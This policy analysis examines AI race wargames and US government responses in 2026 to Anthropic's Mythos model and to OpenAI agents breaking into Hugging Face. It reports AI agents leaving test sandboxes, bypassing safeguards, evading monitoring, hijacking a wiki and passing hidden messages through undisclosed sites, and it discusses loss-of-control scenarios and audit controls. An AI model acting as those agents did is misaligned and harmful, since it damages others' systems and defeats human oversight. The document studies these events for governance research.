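Intelligence Rising is a longer game about an AI race between the United States, China and large technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted almost 200 hours in total.

Usually two teams play governments and two play companies. In each turn a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between lines of AI development. It can keep either decision secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and under some conditions everyone loses.

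Company teams often told governments that safety mattered while giving it a low priority in private. Blocs usually formed along national lines, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between competitors. This was hard to achieve and usually happened only when a government stepped in, for example by nationalising a company or partnering with it, and even then deception was common.

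In the game, American companies and leaders also argued over AI in autonomous weapons, but they reached agreements by trading policies or resources. Hegseth and Amodei negotiated over a similar issue for months without reaching an agreement, perhaps partly because, unlike the players, they had to defend any compromise to employees or voters.

The game is weak evidence about officials in particular. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list AI companies, insurers, think tanks, courses and student groups among the games' organizers. They list no government body, although three games fall under "other". Five more took place at conferences of effective altruists, a community with a strong interest in AI risk.

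The facilitators also influenced the results. All three helped create the game and wrote the paper, and they admit to "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They had to decide, for instance, how safe a team's advanced AI system turned out to be. A facilitator who believes that racing is dangerous may be more likely to rule that a rushed system fails, and the players will then learn the same lesson. The facilitators' records were also incomplete, with documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

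Running the games seems to have changed the facilitators' views. They became much more worried about a race leading to war, and more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially under an agreement that protected the autonomy of Western states. Their account is a rare description of people changing their minds about a safety-related trade-off, though they were also watching four years of real progress in AI, which may explain some of the change.

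### Five futures in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. They compared five possible states of AI in 2030 rather than responding to one crisis.

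Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, match each future with a danger and a response:

| AI in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| About as capable as today, but easier to control | Misuse | Wider adoption and stronger cyberdefences |
| Advanced and mostly controllable | People gradually lose their role in decisions | Coordinated regulation and help with disruption |
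| Two or more controllable superintelligences | War at machine speed | International cooperation to reduce the risk of conflict |
| One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | International cooperation so that it serves humanity |
| One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | The end of humanity | International cooperation to prevent their development |

The table links beliefs about AI to policy measures more directly than any of the RAND exercises. In the first future, AI is a useful tool and the government promotes it, while in the last, AI is an agent beyond control and governments try to stop anyone from building it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list themselves as the table's source, and they adapted the scenarios from a background paper that participants received before the workshop. The table is therefore better evidence of how two analysts connect what AI is with policy than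 of how Canadian officials do.

Workshop participants raised recommendations that went further than those in Robot Insurgency. One was to prevent anyone in the world from developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence until a legitimate process had found the risk tolerable. The workshop asked what governments should do before a disaster, which makes prevention a natural answer, whereas RAND's players had to respond to an attack. Canada's interests may also have made this recommendation easier to suggest, because Canada is not one of the two leading AI powers and would give up less than the United States or China if everyone stopped.

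### What the designers choose

Critics can object that whoever writes the scenario also frames the problem for the players. In Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues "chose to lean into the risk of the loss of control", because many people consider the potential harm very large. A sceptical player could not argue in the second turn that someone controlled the agents. Real officials had more room to disagree after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The designers also write the courses of action that players receive from their imaginary staffs, so a measure may seem popular partly because the designers listed it as an option.

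Some of RAND's donors, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, have long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says that donors have no influence on its findings, and its scenarios are not limited to catastrophic risks. In November 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma 2026) reported the results of 26 games about economic disruption.

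Role-play, like answering a survey, also carries no professional risk. Real politics might push a serving official towards confrontation, so the games could overstate how readily a government would cooperate. The games may still reveal something about players' private beliefs. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties, which suggests that players bring their own politics to a role.

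The exercises also have no control group. RAND did not present the same attack to other groups with a different description of AI, and it made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs, so nobody can tell how much a particular description changed the players' recommendations.

The designers reply that they are trying to find the right questions, and Girven describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. Smith and colleagues argue that games suit problems whose important factors are still unknown. Nobody has seen artificial general intelligence, and there is no agreed definition of it. Smith and colleagues expect American policy on it to develop mainly through crises. Learning what officials would ask in such a crisis can show the government what to prepare.

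By that standard, Robot Insurgency was useful. It identified attribution as a question on which decisions depend, whereas a survey item about "loss of control" takes the cause as given. But four runs without vote counts cannot show how strongly factors are related, which Smith and colleagues write that games can also help identify. They acknowledge elsewhere that judging which policies are best will require many more runs.

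RAND could turn the format into an experiment. Smith and colleagues already plan to vary the scenario, for example by giving future players the means to identify an attacker quickly. They could instead leave the attacker unknown, randomly assign each group a briefing that calls the AI system either a weapon or an agent, and compare how many groups given each briefing recommend contacting Beijing. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 80% of groups, they would need about 40 groups per briefing, or roughly 1,000 players in total. That is a lot for one study, but RAND has already run hundreds of games.

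## Decisions in Washington after the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026 two events gave American officials new information about AI while their parties, offices and donors stayed much the same. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release, which showed how dangerous a model could be in the wrong hands. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which showed that agents could do harm nobody intended. If officials' mental models of AI shape their decisions, the break-in should have made them talk more about AI as an agent and accept stricter controls on developers.

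| Date (2026) | Step | Frame | Measure | Binding? | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Mythos; officials warn banks | Weapon, infrastructure | Early access for defenders | No | Any government say over release |
| 5 May | Three companies agree to government tests | Weapon | Testing before release | No | Power to stop a release |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Weapon, infrastructure | Up to 30 days' early access | On agencies only | Models that act against their developers |
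| June | Draft Great American AI Act | Unclear; covers frontier models as a class | Federal framework | Only if Congress passes it | Unsettled in a draft |
| **July** | **Agents break into Hugging Face** | | | | |
| September | Bill to ban superintelligence | Agent | Ban, pause, new department | Only if Congress passes it | Developers abroad |
| 24 September | Young's letter | Weapon, infrastructure | Talks with developers | No | Duties on developers |
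| 29 September | Order on the term "Super Intelligence" | Tool | A new name | On agencies' wording | Any safety measure |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Partly agent | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | No | Reports to government; a rule for stopping |
| 13 October | Cantwell and Rounds's letter | Agent, infrastructure | Standards, testing, audits, defensive AI | No | Licences and pauses |
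| 3 December | Deadlines for the Accord | Same as the Accord | Dates for teams, auditors and standards | No | A date for finishing the audits |

The break-in cannot explain the first four steps, because they came before it.

### Mythos and the June order

Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. The organisations included large technology companies and banks, and Anthropic had added another 150 by early June, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). Giving defenders a head start is a natural remedy under the infrastructure frame, but Anthropic did so without any official requiring it.

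Much of the early information about the danger also came from Anthropic. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and concluded that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but its practical advantage at finding them was unclear.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the flaws Mythos could apparently find. On 5 May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre evaluate their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

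The White House also began planning an order on AI and cybersecurity. Trump called off the signing on 21 May because he feared for the US lead over China, but the text he signed on 2 June was nearly identical to a draft leaked in May, according to Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable differences: the signed order cut early access from 90 days to 30 and gave the Secretary of Commerce a new consulting role.

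Trump therefore accepted a weaker measure, while the text's description of AI hardly changed. The companies did not get everything they asked for, since some industry officials had wanted only 14 days. The change fits ordinary bargaining over the length of a delay, between those who argued that AI is a race and security agencies that needed time.

The law firm Arnold & Porter still considered the order the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The White House played down that impression, announcing the same day that it was not overseeing all new models, which would be "government overreach". Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need" for something it had dismantled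 in its first year.

The administration's largest move towards oversight came more than a month before the agents' break-in and followed evidence about what a model could do. In June, House Republicans were already warning of models that could find unknown flaws "autonomously", so some of the language that later seemed a response to runaway agents was in use before July.

Treating Mythos as a security matter affected who would make the decisions. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that the order gave the director of the National Security Agency too much discretion over which models qualify for review. He feared the government could "weaponize" this power against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to make the review framework public.

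The withheld framework is dated 31 July, ten days after OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in. The incident could therefore have influenced the final text, but nobody outside the process can check whether it did.

### The draft Great American AI Act

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes it as a nearly 270-page framework for governing frontier models. A draft that long presumably took months to write, so the work may have begun before Anthropic announced Mythos.

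The draft is some evidence that members of both parties were considering federal legislation on frontier models before any agents attacked Hugging Face. It is weaker evidence that they wanted stricter rules, because a federal framework can impose duties on developers, override state laws or do both, and the sponsors could still change the draft during negotiations.

Legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, which gave companies their own reason to want a federal law. A company might prefer one demanding law to dozens of inconsistent ones, or it might hope that Congress would replace the state laws with a weaker federal one.

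### Letters from three senators

By September, other incidents had been reported besides the break-in. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models left a test environment, reached the internet and entered other people's systems without authorisation. Meta had disclosed a testing incident. OpenAI's models had taken over a German wiki for two months, according to The Next Web, and six research groups reported that OpenAI's agents had passed messages through at least ten other undisclosed sites.

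On 24 September Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio to ask for formal discussions between the National Security Council, AI developers and cyber experts (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). Young warned that attacks using AI could hit hospitals and electric grids. His warning combines the weapon and infrastructure frames, and a senator could have written it after Mythos even if no agent had acted on its own. The talks would help officials understand the threat but would not require developers to do anything.

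Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, used the agent frame much more clearly on 13 October. They wrote in a letter that companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken unexpected actions, including "escaping sandboxes, bypassing safeguards, evading monitoring". (A sandbox is an isolated test environment.) The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* quotes the letter. The danger is hard to judge from the number alone, since one incident could be a minor breach of a test's rules and another an attack on a stranger's server.

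The two senators asked the administration to speed up work on safety standards and to give its testing centre enough money and expertise. They wanted the centre, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to be able to test advanced models independently, and qualified outside testers to add to this work.

Rounds had told a hearing in March 2025 that "we can't slow down", though he also asked about AI's dangers that year. In the letter, he and Cantwell described models evading their monitors, but every measure they listed is compatible with his earlier view. Developers can keep training while a laboratory tests models and a standards body writes guidance. Rounds's language about AI had become more alarming, but there is little sign that he had given up the race argument.

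### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

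Sanders fits the prediction for the agent frame better than anyone else in Washington. He organised a private Senate briefing that month on the July incident and what he called the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". None of the speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. In early December he called AI a "national emergency" and again asked Congress for a pause and a ban (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), which securitisation theorists would recognise as a securitising move.

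Sanders has criticised large companies throughout his career, so it is hard to tell how much his view of AI contributed. A ban would appeal both to someone who feared runaway agents and to someone who did not want a few billionaires to control the economy.

The precursor traits are the hardest part to write into law. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalize today's AI. A broad list would ban useful products, but a narrow one could let a developer come very close to superintelligence before the ban applied. Casar has since made a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

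An American ban would also leave foreign developers free to continue, which is the usual objection from people who make the race argument. An agreement with China could answer that objection, but Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety around the beginning of October (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, every group wanted to cooperate with China once it knew that rogue agents were responsible. The real incident was far less serious, since nobody had died and OpenAI identified the agents as its own within two weeks.

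### A new name with the old definition

On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

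Trump defined the new term, Super Intelligence, using the definition of AI already in federal law. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". An email filter that predicts which messages are spam could therefore count as Super Intelligence, which is far from the term's usual meaning.

The old definition is also close to the tool frame, because it assumes that people set the objectives. OpenAI gave its agents an exam, and they decided for themselves that breaking into Hugging Face would help. A lawyer could argue that this fits the definition because people had set the overall goal, but the definition does not draw attention to what went wrong. Trump's order has the same emphasis, praising systems that "amplify human ingenuity" and justifying the name by the technology's promise.

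The name change is a useful natural test because the name became grander while the law, the technology and the officials stayed the same. There is no clear sign that agencies began to treat AI more cautiously or promote it harder, as they might have if a label alone could change safety decisions. The new name cannot have caused the Accord, which came on the same day, and the December deadlines only set dates for what the companies promised that day.

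It is a weak test, however, because only about two months have passed and no comparable federal government kept the old name. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", but California differs from the federal government in too many other ways to serve as a control group.

Federal agencies have not used the term "Super Intelligence" consistently either. Giella found a State Department page that calls a project its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. Half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence still had "AI" in their names. A researcher could compare offices that adopted the term quickly with those that did not, though the quick adopters might be more loyal to Trump.

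Loyalty makes it hard to infer officials' mental models from these words. Trump said that people who still say "artificial intelligence" are "the enemy". An official who now writes "Super Intelligence" may believe that AI surpasses human minds, or may use the term to keep their job. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would use the term only for models that are close to superintelligence in the ordinary sense.

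Trump was interested in a new name for AI before the incidents. At a summit in July 2025 he said of the word "artificial", "I can't stand it", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*. He therefore probably did not choose the new name because agents had escaped their tests. On 4 December 2026 he did connect the new name with caution, saying that AI might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", but he did not propose a measure.

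The name could matter more if Congress puts it into law. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). A new definition could change which systems a statute covers. It could also cause confusion with Sanders and Casar's bill, because one law might use "Super Intelligence" for nearly all AI while another banned "superintelligence".

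### The White House Accord

On the day he changed the name, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of its wording. Each company is to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment.
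2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The first layer includes an agent-frame commitment that was missing from the June order. The companies must ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". In June Trump told prosecutors to pursue people who use AI agents to break into computers. The document he signed in September addresses models that might break in without anyone intending it. This is the clearest change in the administration's language, though the companies may have written the commitment.

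The measures changed in kind but did not clearly become stricter. The June order gives the government early access to a company's most capable models. Under the Accord, auditors report to the company's own board, and the published wording gives the government no right to see what they find. The wording also sets no risk level at which a company must stop training or withhold a model. The signatories acknowledge that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

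The Accord may have changed little for some companies. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. They also had controls against unwanted hacking, but OpenAI's model had bypassed one of these controls to reach the internet. An audit could still help if it showed a board which existing controls did not work.

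Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the Accord, although Microsoft had agreed in May to let the government test its models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start", according to Basu, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

### Deadlines for auditors and safety teams

The Accord had no dates. Trump's new task force adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported, and met the six companies in December. On 3 December the White House published the deadlines they had agreed. They appear in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

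| What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for its technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The dates are an improvement because they make it possible to check whether a company has kept its word. But a company can meet the second deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The standards are internal, so each company could set its own. The commitments are also still voluntary, and a company need only "aim" to hold the board meeting.

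In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors and calls the gap a giant loophole. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring accredited auditors. The concern is still reasonable, because a company that picks and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one, and without an agreed standard, customers cannot easily tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. The start-up AIUC released an audit framework in 2025, but several prominent AI companies contributed to it.

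The Pentagon's Emil Michael attended the December meeting as a vice chair of the task force. Earlier in the year he had argued that Anthropic was a security risk because it might interfere with its own model. Anthropic was now one of six companies the task force trusted to choose an auditor and set internal standards.

### What explains the change?

After July, policymakers in Washington changed their language and some of the measures they offered, but the administration still refused mandatory rules. In June, Trump wrote that "we refuse to stifle this innovation" with burdensome regulation. On the morning of 29 September, after the summer's incidents, he again promised not to "stifle" AI.

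The incidents explain some of the new wording very well. The promise about unintended access closely matches what the companies had disclosed, and the Accord covers training as well as deployment, which matters because the Hugging Face agents were in a test. The incidents explain the choice of remedy less well. OpenAI took more than a week to discover what its agents had done, so an obvious response would have been a duty to monitor agents and report incidents quickly. The Accord includes monitoring but no duty to report to anyone outside the company.

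Company interests help explain that omission. Internal teams and private audits cost far less than a licence or a delay, and they may reassure customers after the summer's incidents. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned". Companies can also influence how officials understand AI. Transformer reports that Congress lacks technical staff and that company-sponsored briefings fill the gap. It also reports that in 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million together. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation described staff who tell him "my boss wants to do something on AI" but have no further instructions. A legislator without a specific plan may adopt the briefer's view of what AI is and what to do about it.

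But the industry was divided. Webindia123 reports that before the White House summit, technology executives suggested that developers should slow frontier AI or risk losing control of it. Amodei was the most prominent advocate of slowing down, so Trump refused something that at least part of the industry wanted. His refusal is easier to explain if he sincerely sees AI as a national asset, and Basu reports that he increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. He may also have been listening to other companies and to Sacks.

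Public opinion alone can't explain why politicians changed their language in September, because in April a majority of American voters already preferred stricter AI rules to keeping the lead over China. The incidents may have made politicians expect voters to care more, especially with congressional elections in November, but neither Young nor Cantwell was up for re-election that year.

Party affiliation explains the reaction to the name quite well, since Newsom and Lieu, both Democrats, rejected it. It also helps explain who proposed a ban. It does not explain why Rounds joined Cantwell or why Young pressed a Republican White House for more oversight. Rounds and Young, both Republicans, asked for measures that Trump could accept without contradicting himself, so their letters broke with their party much less than Josh Hawley's call for liability did.

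It is still plausible that some of these people changed their mental models, but the evidence is thin. Rounds's language changed more than the measures he supported, and Sanders's bill is consistent with his decades-long distrust of large companies. The best evidence would be a politician who opposed compulsory testing in June, supported it in October and had nothing else to gain from the change. None of the main steps in Washington that year provides such a case.
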